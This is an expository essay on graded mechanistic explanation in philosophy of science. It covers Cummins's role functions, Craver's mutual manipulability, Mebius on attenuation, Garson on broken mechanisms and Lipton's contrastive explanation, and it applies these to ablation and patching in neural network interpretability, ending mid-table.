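# Graded mechanistic explanation: how well components perform their functions, in philosophy of science and in neural network interpretability

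## Mechanisms, functions and what comes in degrees

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, their activities and how they fit together. Physiologists explain blood circulation this way, in terms of the heart, vessels and valves, and neuroscientists do the same for how one nerve cell passes a signal to the next. Philosophers of science began studying this form of explanation in earnest around 2000, mostly using cases from biology. Researchers now look for the same kind of explanation for artificial neural networks.

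Most mechanistic explanations assign a function to each part. For example, the heart pumps blood and the kidneys filter it. A graded mechanistic explanation also covers how well a part performs its function: how much of the effect it produces, what resources it uses, and why it does better or worse than another part with the same function. One heart may pump five litres of blood a minute and another three. Both have the function of pumping blood, so a biologist must look beyond that function to explain the difference.

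### What a mechanism is

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Later work starts from this definition, among others. Entities are the things in the mechanism, and activities are what those things do. In chemical neurotransmission, for example, a nerve cell releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and so change that cell's voltage. An explanation that omits any of these steps is incomplete.

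Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Their example is the heart, in which four chambers contract and relax and four valves stop blood from flowing backwards, all of which must happen in the right order and at the right moment. They objected that the older definition, in which a mechanism runs from a start to a finish, makes mechanisms sound like production lines, whereas a heart constantly responds to the larger system around it.

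Both definitions turned out to be too narrow for some purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) records a "minimal" definition that many authors have since adopted. It requires neither regularity, because some mechanisms work only once, nor function, because some mechanisms serve no end. On this definition, a mechanism is a set of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon, and a component is a part whose activity contributes to that phenomenon. But grading a component requires knowing what it is supposed to contribute, which the minimal definition does not specify. A landslide has a mechanism, for example, but its boulders have no function to perform well or badly.

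Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, borrows the contrast from the philosopher William Wimsatt and illustrates it with the circulatory system and a glass of gin. The volume of the gin is the sum of the volumes of its portions, so rearranging the portions does not change the total, and pouring away a tenth of the gin removes a tenth of the volume. In the circulatory system, hearts and kidneys cannot change places, and the loss of function is not proportional to the amount removed. The valves are a small part of the system by weight, but the circulation fails without them. We therefore cannot assume that each component of a mechanism has a share in the result and that the shares add up to the whole.

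### Where role functions come from

Most mechanists use a notion of function that goes back to Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*. On his account, the function of the heart helps to explain a capacity of the system that contains it. Earlier philosophers had mostly assumed that stating a thing's function explains why it is there. Cummins thought this was a mistake about natural systems. A sundial has a pointer because somebody wanted a shadow on the dial, but the fact that hearts circulate blood does not explain in the same way why vertebrates have them.

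His definition runs as follows. Let *s* be a system with a capacity to ψ, and let *x* be something in it. Then *x* functions as a φ in *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of the capacity to ψ, when two conditions hold:

- *x* is capable of φ-ing in *s*;
- *A* appropriately and adequately accounts for the capacity of *s* to ψ, in part by appeal to the capacity of *x* to φ.

If *x* is the heart, φ is pumping, *s* is the circulatory system and ψ is the transport of food, oxygen and wastes, then the heart has the function of pumping. The heart also makes a noise, but that is not its function in the usual analysis of how the body transports oxygen, because the noise plays no part in that analysis. A component's role function is what it does that contributes to the behaviour of the whole mechanism, and it is always relative to an analysis. For example, a worker on an assembly line that makes two products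 may have one function with respect to the first product and another, or none, with respect to the second.

Two consequences bear on how well components perform. First, a thing can have a role function without being necessary for the result. Cummins gives the example of his own left kidney, whose function is to remove wastes from his blood even though his right kidney would normally manage without it. Second, he observes that the fact that a function is performed does not determine how it is performed. A heart and an artificial pump can both keep the blood moving, so one can infer from circulation alone that there is some circulator, but not which one.

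The first of the two conditions seems to be yes-or-no. A thing that functions as a pump must be capable of pumping, but the definition doesn't specify how much. Cummins does speak of degrees, but he applies them to how appropriate it is to talk of functions at all, not to how well the heart pumps. He argues that an analysis in terms of functions is more interesting the more the component capacities differ from the capacity they explain, both in simplicity and in kind, and the more complex the organisation that links them. Analysing the sound of the circulation into the sounds of its parts would be correct but nearly pointless, since the parts do much the same thing as the whole.

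Cummins comes closer to a graded account in passing, while criticising the philosopher Carl Hempel. He says that to be in working order is to be capable of performing one's functions, and to be in effective working order is to be capable of performing them effectively. A graded account would begin with the word "effectively", which Cummins leaves unanalysed because his argument does not need an analysis of it.

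Craver adopted the definition but restricted Cummins's "systems" to mechanisms, and he required a description of a component's role to include how the component is organised with the others in space and time. Such a description involves quantities, because it covers which components act on which and also "where, when, how much, and how often". For example, the heart's size suits the great vessels on either side of it, so that it delivers blood in regular volumes and within a certain range of rate and pressure. Machamer and colleagues had likewise allowed that one can tell activities apart by their rate, their duration and the energy they require.

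So the mechanists already had what they needed for a graded account, but they used it to say what kind of activity a component performs and where that activity belongs in the mechanism. If the heart's role includes a range of volumes, a heart can fall within that range or short of it by a little or a lot, which the word "pump" alone does not convey. In his discussion of organisation, Craver does not offer a way to score the shortfall.

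### A test for relevance, written for values

Not everything inside a system belongs to the mechanism for a given phenomenon. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a mechanism's behaviour and the parts whose activities make up that behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the question of how children become able to recall episodes from their lives, which is about causal history, from the question of how people encode such memories, which requires breaking the capacity down into its working parts. Constitutive relevance concerns the second question.

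In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test for it that philosophers know as mutual manipulability. The part must lie within the system. Beyond that, changing the part's activity must change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole must change the part's activity. Van Eck and Gervais (2016), in *Difference making, explanatory relevance, and mechanistic models*, quote the two conditionals in which he set this out. With φ for the activity of the part and ψ for the behaviour of the whole, they come to this:

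- CR1: if an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, then ψ takes the value *f*(φ₁).
- CR2: if an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, then φ takes the value *f*(ψ₁).

An ideal intervention, roughly, changes its target and affects anything else only through that target. The letter *f* stands for whatever function relates the two values, and that function may differ between the two lines.

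If φ is the number of times a heart beats in a minute, ψ is the litres of blood that circulate in a minute, and every beat moves 70 millilitres whatever the rate, then *f*(φ) = 0.07φ. CR1 is illustrated by a cardiologist using a pacemaker to raise the rate from 60 to 70, which increases circulation from 4.2 to 4.9 litres a minute. CR2 is illustrated by making the person run, so that the circulation as a whole has to deliver more and the heart beats faster.

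Van Eck and Gervais point out that the conditionals cover changes in how φ or ψ occurs, as well as cases where an intervention brings φ or ψ about or eliminates it. In the second kind of case, the variable takes the value 1 or 0. Stopping the heart is then one of many possible settings. They also distinguish impaired eyesight, where a person has the capacity to see but exercises it badly, from blindness, where the capacity is missing. Both fit the scheme as values of ψ. The scheme can therefore describe attenuation, the weakening of a mechanism that still operates, without any extra concepts.

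The conditionals still fall short of a graded account. They separate relevant parts from irrelevant ones, and any change in ψ is enough for a part to count as relevant. A part that alters the circulation by a thousandth qualifies, just as the heart does. Finding the size of the difference requires measuring *f*, whose shape can matter as much as its slope. Losing a tenth of one's kidney tissue may hardly affect the removal of wastes, while losing the same amount when little tissue remains could be fatal. Even a measured *f* does not show which value counts as the part doing well. It gives 4.2 litres for 60 beats, but not whether 4.2 litres is enough.

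Other philosophers would leave such differences out of the explanation. Van Eck and Gervais contrast Craver with Michael Strevens, for whom a factor is explanatory only if it affects whether the phenomenon occurred at all, and not just how it occurred. On that view, the difference between 60 and 70 beats a minute does not help explain why blood circulates. But van Eck and Gervais also note that Strevens lets many sorts of thing be the phenomenon, including properties and regularities. If the phenomenon is that this heart moves 4.2 litres a minute and not 4.9, the heart rate affects whether it occurs and so belongs in the explanation. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how finely one describes the phenomenon, and a person who asks for a graded explanation has described it finely.

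A heavier criticism of the test is that a whole and its parts are not independent, so intervening on the behaviour of the whole directly changes some of the parts. The ideal intervention that CR2 calls for therefore seems impossible. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that the idea is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the test offers only a sufficient condition, since some parts that seem relevant fail it, and that requiring a part to lie "within" the system presupposes a boundary that only judgements of relevance can draw.

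In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich replied that a component is constitutively relevant when it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output, and that the experiments behind mutual manipulability are evidence for this. A physiologist can change an input by making someone run and observe how the heart responds, or change the heart with a pacemaker and observe the output. Both are ordinary causal experiments, and neither requires a whole to act mysteriously on its parts. This repair looks sound, and it is compatible with a graded account because each link in the chain from input to output still relates one value to another.

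### Effectiveness, efficiency, contribution and fit

People who say that a component works "partly" or "80 per cent" may mean any of four quantities, which can vary independently. To distinguish them, suppose a cooling system needs a pump that moves 5 litres of water a minute, and an engineer tests three pumps.

| Pump | Flow (litres a minute) | Power (watts) | Effectiveness | Efficiency (litres a minute per watt) |
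|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 | 100% | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 80% | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | any | 0% | 0 |

Effectiveness is the share of the required effect that a component delivers. Pump A delivers all 5 of the required litres, so it is 100% effective, and pump B delivers 4, so it is 80% effective. Effectiveness depends on the requirement as much as on the pump. With no change to its workings, B would be 100% effective if 4 litres were required and 50% effective if 8 were. It is hard to say what sets the requirement in biology, and harder in a neural network, whose parts nobody designed individually.

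Efficiency is the effect delivered per unit of a stated resource. B moves twice as much water per watt as A, so it is more efficient in its use of power even though it is less effective. The resource has to be stated because choosing a different one can reverse the ranking. If B weighed three times as much as A, it would move less water per kilogram of pump.

Pump C moves nothing, which shows a limit in Cummins's definition. Because C cannot pump, it fails the first condition, so strictly it does not function as a pump and has no function to perform at 0%. In a footnote, Cummins concedes that one may say a thing's function is to prevent accidents even if it cannot do so, but he ties this usage to the intentions of designers and users and sets it aside. An engineer can appeal to such intentions. Counting C as a failed pump, rather than a lump of metal in the pipe, requires a standard from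 outside the analysis of what the system can currently do.

Contribution is the share of the whole system's behaviour that depends on a component. If B moves 4 litres a minute beside a large pump that moves 16, B contributes 20% of the total flow. It is still 80% effective against its own requirement of 5 litres a minute. If the large pump slows to 4 litres a minute, B's contribution rises to half, although B has not changed.

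The contributions sum to the total because the flows of pumps running side by side add. This does not hold in other arrangements. If two pumps sit in a single line and water gets through only when both are running, removing either one stops the flow. Each then accounts for 100% of the flow if we measure contribution by what the system loses. Or suppose that the large pump speeds up whenever B stops, bringing the total back to 20. Removing B then leaves the total flow unchanged, although B was carrying a fifth of the water before its removal. Cummins's left kidney is a case of this sort. How much a component carries and how much the system loses without it are both reasonable things to measure, and anyone who quotes a figure for contribution should say which of them it is. Experiments most often give the loss on removal.

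Fit, unlike the other three, is a property of a description. Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that people explain mechanisms using models, which can be diagrams, equations, verbal accounts or mental pictures, and that a mechanism in nature explains nothing by itself. A model can be wrong about a mechanism that is working well. Suppose the engineer's model of pump B predicts 3.6 litres a minute, but the pump moves 4. The 10% error is a fault in the model. An engineer who relied on the model would put B's effectiveness at 72%, which is 8 points too low, and blame the pump for the difference. Conversely, a model that predicts no flow from pump C fits exactly, even though C is useless.

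How accurately a model must describe a mechanism's workings depends on the model's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a description that is accurate enough for its purpose "how-actually-enough". It also warns against models that describe only inputs and outputs. A chart of B's flow at every voltage could be accurate to three decimal places without showing why B moves 4 litres where A moves 5.

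That "why" is the part of a graded explanation missing from the four numbers. To answer it, the engineer has to open the pump, and the answer depends on the contrast case, the condition or component with which the performance is compared. B may move less water than pump A because it has a smaller impeller, the bladed wheel that drives the water. It may move less than it did when new because a seal is worn. Ten years of gritty water would explain how the seal became worn, while the leak past the seal explains how the flow falls short now. All these answers can be true at once of a pump that moves 4 litres a minute.

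### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from an input to its output, which vary with the input. The calculation proceeds in stages, or layers, each of which works on the results of earlier ones. The simplest unit, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A common curve turns every negative sum into zero, so the neuron is inactive on some inputs and active to varying degrees on others.

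Language models such as GPT-4 are neural networks called transformers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token by a long list of activations. Every layer adds something to these lists. The model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for each token that might come next. Some layers consist of neurons, and others consist of attention heads, which move information from one token's list to another's. For each token, a head computes scores for that token and the ones before it. The scores add up to 1, and the head mixes information from those positions in proportion to them. A layer typically holds many heads, which may develop quite different jobs in training. Researchers also treat a learned direction as a component. A direction is a pattern across many activations, and it can be present in a list strongly, weakly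 or not at all.

Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, which they can't do as fully with a brain, but the numbers alone explain little. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, remark that one could in principle write a language model out as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this would be useless as an explanation of what it does in a given context. They use "mechanistic interpretability" broadly, to mean the search for mechanistic explanations of such networks, and they borrow the vocabulary of components, activities and organisation from the philosophy of biology. A circuit, in this field, is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

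It takes experiments to show that the components of a proposed circuit have the role functions assigned to them. In probing, a common method, researchers train a small separate program to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, off the activations. Millière and Buckner explain why a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses that property. If someone threw wooden letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the word would play no role in what the pond does. Reading an attention head's scores has a similar weakness, since a head may draw heavily on a token without much effect on the output. A component has a role function only if its activity contributes to what the whole network does, and researchers have to intervene to find out whether it does.

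Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher sets a component's activity to zero, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, and observes how the output changes. Biologists do much the same when they knock out a gene. Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.6 when one attention head is ablated. The drop of 0.3 measures the head's contribution on that input, meaning what the system loses without it. It does not measure the head's effectiveness, which would require a standard for how much the head should contribute. Researchers can also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and score how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit still reproduces. They call this measure of fit faithfulness.

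Patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and stores the activations, then runs it on the same sentence with the Colosseum in place of the tower. The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence again, overwriting the output of one head with the value stored from the first run. If the model now gives "Paris" a higher probability, that head carries information that affects the answer, and the size of the shift indicates how much. In Craver's terms, the researcher has set φ to a chosen value and measured ψ. Instead of using a stored value, the researcher can also multiply a head's output by a half, or by two, and trace the curve *f* point by point. A cardiologist can do the same with a pacemaker, but only within the range the patient can survive.

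## Weakened mechanisms and failed mechanisms

Biologists and doctors often explain poor performance by pointing to something missing, as when they attribute scurvy to a lack of vitamin C. Such explanations are awkward for philosophers who think of mechanisms as things acting on one another, because a missing thing cannot act. Philosophers trying to solve this problem came to disagree about whether a mechanism that lacks something has failed or only weakened.

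### Absences and failure

Mebius (2014), in *A weakened mechanism is still a mechanism*, traces the problem to the idea that a cause produces its effect by passing on energy or force. He quotes the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer on a gardener who doesn't water some flowers. No energy flows from the gardener to the flowers, yet the lack of water seems to explain why they wilt.

In 2013, the philosopher Benjamin Barros proposed a way round this. He compares a mechanism that fails with a baseline mechanism that works, and cites the absence to explain why the outcomes differ. The absence does not have to act on anything, because it only marks the difference between the two cases. The comparison also limits how many absences count as causes. The neighbours didn't water the flowers either, but their inaction makes no difference because they don't water them in the baseline case.

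Barros describes a device that strikes matches in ordinary air. In a box of pure nitrogen, the device goes through the same motions, but the match does not light because there is no oxygen. Oxygen is a background condition here, since it is not part of the device. In his other example, a gun will not fire because its firing mechanism is missing a part, such as a spring.

Both examples are meant to end in total failure, with no flame and no shot. But a real match head contains a compound that supplies oxygen, so even in nitrogen it would probably flare for a moment before going out. That flare would be a failure if the device was supposed to light a candle, but a partial success if it was supposed to give a flash.

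### Attenuation and enhancement

Mebius objects to the word "failure" because, he argues, a failed mechanism has completely lost its ability to operate. In living things the loss is usually gradual, so a mechanism can lack something and still work, only less strongly. He calls this attenuation and suggests that it is more common in biology than failure. An absence can also strengthen a mechanism if the missing thing used to inhibit it, which he calls enhancement.

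Some absences are part of a mechanism's normal operation. Mebius describes a receptor on nerve cells with a magnesium ion blocking its channel. When the ion leaves, calcium flows in and the connection between two cells grows stronger, a process neuroscientists use as a model of learning. The absence of magnesium helps explain why the connection strengthens.

Mebius thinks that the effects of absences lie on a continuous scale, an idea he takes from electrical engineering. An attenuator reduces the power of a signal without changing the shape of its wave, and an amplifier increases the power. If *x* is the height of the wave going in and *y* is the height coming out, then *y* = *gx*, where *g* is a number called the gain. An attenuator has a gain between 0 and 1, an amplifier has a gain above 1, and a device with a gain of 0 has failed.

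A heart that keeps its usual rhythm but moves 4 litres of blood a minute instead of 5 resembles an attenuator with a gain of 0.8. A heart that beats irregularly might also move 4 litres, but the pattern of its output has changed too, which the gain doesn't measure. Mebius distinguishes these cases and reserves "malfunction" for those that are not mere attenuation. Letting the two categories overlap is more useful, because a heart can fall below the standard for a healthy heart just by becoming weaker. Attenuation can also occur without malfunction, as when a healthy heart slows during sleep and its output falls.

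Barros could accept most of this. His method compares two outcomes, and neither has to be zero. If a match burns brightly in ordinary air and dimly in air with less oxygen, the missing oxygen explains the dimness in the same way that it explained the absence of a flame. Mebius wants to keep the baseline and the comparison, so his disagreement with Barros is mainly about which outcomes to compare.

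Mebius ends his paper with a stronger claim, that failure by degrees is incompatible with the view that mechanisms produce their effects. This seems wrong. A heart that moves 3 litres a minute produces that flow by pushing blood, just as a healthy heart does. Only the missing 2 litres are puzzling on the production view, and comparing the heart with a healthy one explains them. Total failure is harder to explain on that view, because the mechanism then produces nothing.

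### The medical examples

Mebius supports his argument with several medical cases, some of which need correcting. The corrections show that a component's output can shrink without the whole system doing worse, and can grow while the system does worse.

Lactase is an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the sugar in milk, into smaller sugars that the gut can absorb. People with too little of it may get stomach pains from milk. Mebius distinguishes a shortage of lactase from the complete absence of its gene. He traces a chain of effects from the absent gene to avoiding milk, calcium deficiency and finally bone disease. Few people with lactose intolerance lack the gene, however. In most, the gut makes less lactase after childhood, and many can still drink a glass of milk without symptoms. These cases support his general point better than the missing gene does.

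His next example is Parkinson's disease, in which cells that make the signalling chemical dopamine gradually die. He describes the result as a gradual loss of memory and other mental abilities. The disease can affect memory, but its most typical symptoms are slow movement, stiffness and trembling. These usually become noticeable only after a large share of the cells has died. So, as with kidney tissue, a gradual loss of cells does not show that performance declines at the same pace.

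Mebius's diabetes example needs the most correction. He describes the body as making no insulin in type 1 diabetes and too little in type 2. Since type 2 is far more common, he takes this as evidence that attenuation is more common than failure. One pair of diseases is weak evidence for a claim about biology as a whole, even if the claim is plausible. Type 2 also involves insulin resistance, in which cells respond weakly to insulin. The pancreas often compensates at first by making more insulin than before, and falls behind only later.

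Suppose a person needed and produced 40 units of insulin a day when healthy, but now needs 80 because of insulin resistance and produces 60. The pancreas is making 50% more insulin than before, but it is only 75% effective because the body's requirement has doubled. "Attenuated" and "enhanced" describe a mechanism relative to a baseline, so they cannot replace a measure of effectiveness, which is relative to a requirement. In this patient, the cells' response to insulin has weakened, but the pancreas is the organ that fails to meet the requirement.

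Mebius's example of enhancement is drugs that act on serotonin, another signalling chemical. After a nerve cell releases serotonin, transporter molecules carry it back into the cell. The drugs block these transporters, so more serotonin stays between the cells. (He also says that the drugs reduce the breakdown of serotonin, but a different class of antidepressant does that.) He calls this an absence of removal agents, but the transporters are still there, so one could equally cite the presence of the drug that blocks them. Belgian Blue cattle are a clearer example, because they lack a working version of a protein that limits muscle growth and become extremely muscular.

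An enhanced mechanism isn't necessarily better. The calves of these muscular cattle are often too big for a normal birth. An insulin overdose can kill a person by lowering blood sugar too far.

Mebius also cites the titles of two scientific articles with the word "attenuation" or "attenuates" in them, but neither seems to help him. One is about a drug that slows the death of dopamine cells, so the drug's presence weakens a harmful process. The other is about how the brain's own movement commands reduce sensations, which appears to be normal brain activity. His argument depends on the disease examples, which, once corrected, do support the view that mechanisms often keep working in a weakened state.

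### How weak a mechanism can become

If a weakened mechanism is still a mechanism, how weak can it become before it is a different one? Mebius raises this question and leaves it open. Philosophers usually identify a mechanism by the phenomenon it explains, so a large enough change in the phenomenon ought to mean a different mechanism. But it is hard to say how large. His example is the heart rate, for which 60 to 100 beats a minute counts as normal. He asks whether a heart that beats 101 times is diseased, and whether one that beats 59 times is malfunctioning. (Many athletes have a resting rate below 60 and are perfectly healthy.)

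These heart rates raise the question of at what point a heart stops being healthy. The following cases show that this question is separate from whether the heart is still the same mechanism. The figures are only illustrative.

| Heart | Blood moved (litres a minute) | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | Nothing |
| Slightly weak | 4 | The muscle contracts with less force |
| Very weak | 2 | The muscle contracts with much less force |
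| Fibrillating | about 0 | The muscle fibres contract out of step |
| Stopped | 0 | The muscle does not contract |
| Assisted by an implanted pump | 5 | A motor moves most of the blood |

There is no obvious place to draw a line as the flow falls from 5 litres a minute to 2. If it fell a millilitre at a time, the same chambers and valves would still do the same things in the same order at every step. The person would become ill at some point, and would probably die if the flow stayed at 2 litres, but only the numbers in the explanation of how the blood moves would change.

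In fibrillation, by contrast, the fibres of the heart muscle still contract, but out of step, so the heart quivers and moves almost no blood. The parts and some of their activities remain, but their organisation is gone. If a mechanism has to produce its phenomenon, as Machamer and colleagues' definition suggests, a fibrillating heart is not a mechanism for moving blood. Yet an electric shock can restore the rhythm within seconds. It's more natural to say that the heart was a mechanism for pumping all along, but temporarily unable to pump, than to say that the shock created a new mechanism.

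By contrast, the heart with an implanted pump has the same flow as the healthy heart, but a motor now does most of the pumping, so the explanation is different. The amount of output is thus a poor guide to whether a mechanism is still the same. Its parts, their activities and their organisation are a better guide, although these can also change gradually, for example when surgeons replace the valves one at a time.

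The answer also depends on how one describes the phenomenon. If it is "moving 5 litres a minute", a heart that moves 4 litres produces a different phenomenon. If it is "moving blood", the phenomenon continues as long as there is some flow. A graded explanation needs the second description, because comparing 4 litres with 5 makes sense only if both are amounts of the same thing. There may still be no sharp boundary near zero, but this is much less of a difficulty for someone who can report the flow than for someone who must say whether the phenomenon is present.

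### Mechanisms that serve functions

To call the stopped heart a mechanism for pumping, we need an account that lets something be a mechanism for pumping even when it can't pump. In *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, Garson (2013) argues that *X* is a mechanism for *Y*, or part of one, only if *Y* is the function of *X*. A dolphin's fin can get caught in nets, but it isn't a mechanism for getting caught, because that isn't its function. Garson also gives the example of the toilet in his home, which is a mechanism for disposing of waste even though a corroded plug prevents it from doing so.

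It follows that there are no mechanisms for diseases, because no part of the body has the function of causing disease. The heart is a mechanism for circulating blood, and heart disease results when something disrupts it. Garson also cites myasthenia gravis, in which the immune system attacks the receptors that let nerves control muscles. These receptors are part of a mechanism for contracting muscles, and he says that paralysis results when they cannot perform their function. In most patients, however, the muscles tire and weaken but still move, so the disease is also a good example of attenuation.

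Garson's rule would exclude very little if a thing's function depended on what researchers wanted to explain, as it does for Cummins and Craver. Someone studying paralysis could then say that the receptors have the function of causing it. A researcher who wanted to kill insects could likewise grade an insect's gut highly for absorbing poison quickly. Garson points out that pesticide researchers instead say that a poison disrupts the insect's normal functions, which suggests that they use the same standard of good performance as other biologists. He bases this on a casual reading of a few journals, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

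He also gives a practical reason for his view. An organ can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right, so it saves effort to learn how the organ works and then explain its diseases as disruptions. In an embryo, for example, a flat sheet of cells folds into the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. If the front end does not close, the result is anencephaly, in which much of the brain is missing. A researcher who knows how the tube normally folds can then work out that if the rear end stayed open, the result would be spina bifida. Looking for a separate mechanism for each disorder might lead the researcher to miss the connection between them.

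Biologists do write about mechanisms for diseases, but Garson replies that this is often shorthand. For example, the press reported that one article had identified a mechanism for the spread of cancer, but he found that the article described how cells stretch and move, a healthy ability that cancer can exploit. He admits that some true exceptions probably exist but thinks they are infrequent.

Garson, in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, a later paper, states what it takes for *X* to be a broken mechanism for *Y*. Two things must be true:

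- *X* is a mechanism for *Y*;
- *X* cannot perform *Y*, for some internal reason and not just because it is in the wrong environment.

An unplugged blender therefore isn't broken, and neither is Barros's match-striking device in nitrogen, but a gun without its spring is. Garson argues that many standard definitions cannot allow both conditions to hold at once, because they count something as a mechanism for *Y* only if it can do *Y*. His own account allows this because it makes a thing's function depend on its history and not just on its present abilities. (Which kind of history matters is part of the wider question of where norms come from.) A useless water pump can then have the function of moving water and perform it at 0%, which Cummins's definition did not permit.

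Partial performance fits Garson's account less well. A heart that moves 3 litres a minute can circulate blood, so by the second condition it is not broken. One could write an amount into the function, such as "circulating at least 4 litres a minute at rest", but then "broken" would apply equally to a heart that moves 3.9 litres and one that moves nothing. Garson quotes scientists who speak of "impairments" of memory mechanisms in Alzheimer's disease, and an impaired mechanism may still partly perform its function. The natural repair, which would require no other change to his account, is to replace "cannot perform *Y*" with a statement of how much of *Y* the mechanism can deliver.

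Garson says that mechanisms are strictly processes that take place in organs, not the organs themselves, which also complicates the case of complete failure. A weak heart still contains a pumping process that one can grade, but a stopped heart contains none, so it is unclear what is broken unless one goes back to speaking of the heart itself.

### Disease as a broken version of the normal

The philosopher Sara Moghaddam-Taaheri had defended a similar position in 2011, in reply to Mauro Nervi, who had argued that doctors often understand a disease better if they treat it as having its own mechanism. She argued that it is more useful, especially for designing drugs, to treat a disease mechanism as the normal mechanism with a break in it. Garson cites her as an ally. The main difference is that she is willing to call the damaged arrangement a disease mechanism, whereas he would call it only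 a damaged mechanism for something healthy.

Her view is useful for graded explanation because one can take the diagram of the normal mechanism, find the altered part and follow the consequences. In insulin resistance, the diagram still shows the pancreas releasing insulin and the insulin reaching the cells, but one reduces the size of the cells' response. The method works just as well when a part has weakened as when it has stopped, although the word "break" suggests a part that has stopped. It requires knowing the normal mechanism first, and Van Eck and Gervais likewise say that one identifies a malfunction against a background of normal function.

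Nervi's view makes the comparison harder. If a disease has its own mechanism, the parts of that mechanism may have roles that don't exist in the healthy body, so one cannot simply measure their effect as a percentage of normal. One would have to compare the two mechanisms by an outcome they share, such as blood sugar.

Both approaches may be insufficient when the fault lies in how the parts interact. Groß (2011) thought both Moghaddam-Taaheri and Nervi had said something important, but that in many cases only a view of the whole system can show how disease relates to normal function. Etxeberria (2016), in *Biological Organization and Pathology*, describes an approach in which diseases are total or partial failures of parts to contribute to what the body does, which leaves room for degrees. But she warns that it may be too optimistic to equate disease with a broken mechanism when the problem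 involves complex forms of organisation that biologists don't understand well.

Long-term heart failure illustrates the difficulty. When a weak heart moves too little blood, hormones tighten blood vessels and make the kidneys retain salt and water. This helps maintain blood pressure for a while, but the heart then has to push harder and becomes weaker still. The kidneys are responding to low flow much as healthy kidneys would. If a doctor graded each organ separately against its normal function, the kidneys could score well even while helping to make the patient worse.

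## Explaining impaired performance by contrast

To explain why a patient with heart failure is getting worse, a doctor has to separate what has gone wrong from what is still working normally. Philosophers have studied how comparing a faulty system with a working one can help to do this.

### Why this rather than that

In *Making a Difference* (1993), the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?" His example is a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stores explains why the famine struck India rather than other countries that had a drought. Lipton's term for the contrast case, the "that" in such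 a question, is the foil.

He suggests that a good answer cites a cause that has no counterpart in the contrast case. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the difference if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones also had untreated syphilis.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser rule: cite a cause of what happened that would not have caused the alternative. Lipton objects that this rule allows causes that don't explain the contrast. Suppose two water pumps, A and B, both have worn seals, but only B falls short of the required flow. B's worn seal satisfies Lewis's rule because it reduces B's flow and could never have reduced A's. But it doesn't explain why B fell short rather than A, because A's seal is just as worn.

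Lipton thinks that we often compare one thing with another as a substitute for comparing it with how it would have been otherwise, which nobody can do. A cardiologist who compares a patient's heart with a volunteer's wants to know how the patient's own heart would have differed if it had pumped normally. The answer depends on the choice of substitute. A comparison with a volunteer of the patient's age leaves out the effects of ageing, because both hearts have aged, whereas a comparison with the patient's own heart 30 years ago includes them.

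Lipton also points out that an event can fail to happen in many ways, so "why did this happen?" may be too vague to answer without a contrast case. The problem is worse for amounts. A heart that pumps 3 litres of blood a minute could have pumped 5, or 2. We ask why it pumps 3 rather than 5 to find out what weakens it, and why it pumps 3 rather than 2 to find out what is keeping the patient alive.

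He leaves open what to do when the two cases differ in several ways, as they usually do when performance is merely reduced. Blood flow is the number of heartbeats a minute multiplied by the volume moved per beat. Suppose a healthy heart beats 60 times a minute and moves 70 millilitres per beat, or 4.2 litres a minute. A patient's heart beats 50 times a minute and moves 60 millilitres per beat, or 3 litres a minute, which is 1.2 litres a minute less.

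- Restoring only the rate gives 60 × 60 millilitres, or 3.6 litres, a gain of 0.6.
- Restoring only the amount per beat gives 50 × 70 millilitres, or 3.5 litres, a gain of 0.5.
- Restoring both gives 4.2 litres, a gain of 1.2.

The separate gains add up to only 1.1 litres. The last 0.1 appears only when both are restored, so there is no one correct way to divide the shortfall between the two causes. One difference can also partly offset another. If another patient's heart beats 80 times a minute but moves only 40 millilitres per beat, the flow is 3.2 litres. The fast rate partly compensates for the weak beats, since at 60 beats a minute the flow would be 2.4 litres.

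### Faults and common factors

Lipton's best-known example in the paper is a car that belches smoke. He imagines that God gives the owner a complete explanation, with all the laws and conditions from which the smoke follows. This explanation may not help much in fixing the car, because many causes of the smoke also make the car run, and removing one might just stop the engine. The owner would do better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

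Van Eck and Gervais use the car to distinguish four classes of factor.

| What the factor affects | Example | What happens if one removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the malfunction | An oil leak | The smoke clears and the car runs normally |
| Both the malfunction and normal function | The sparks in the engine | The engine stops, and so does the smoke |
| Only normal function | The turning of the wheels | The car stays put but still smokes |
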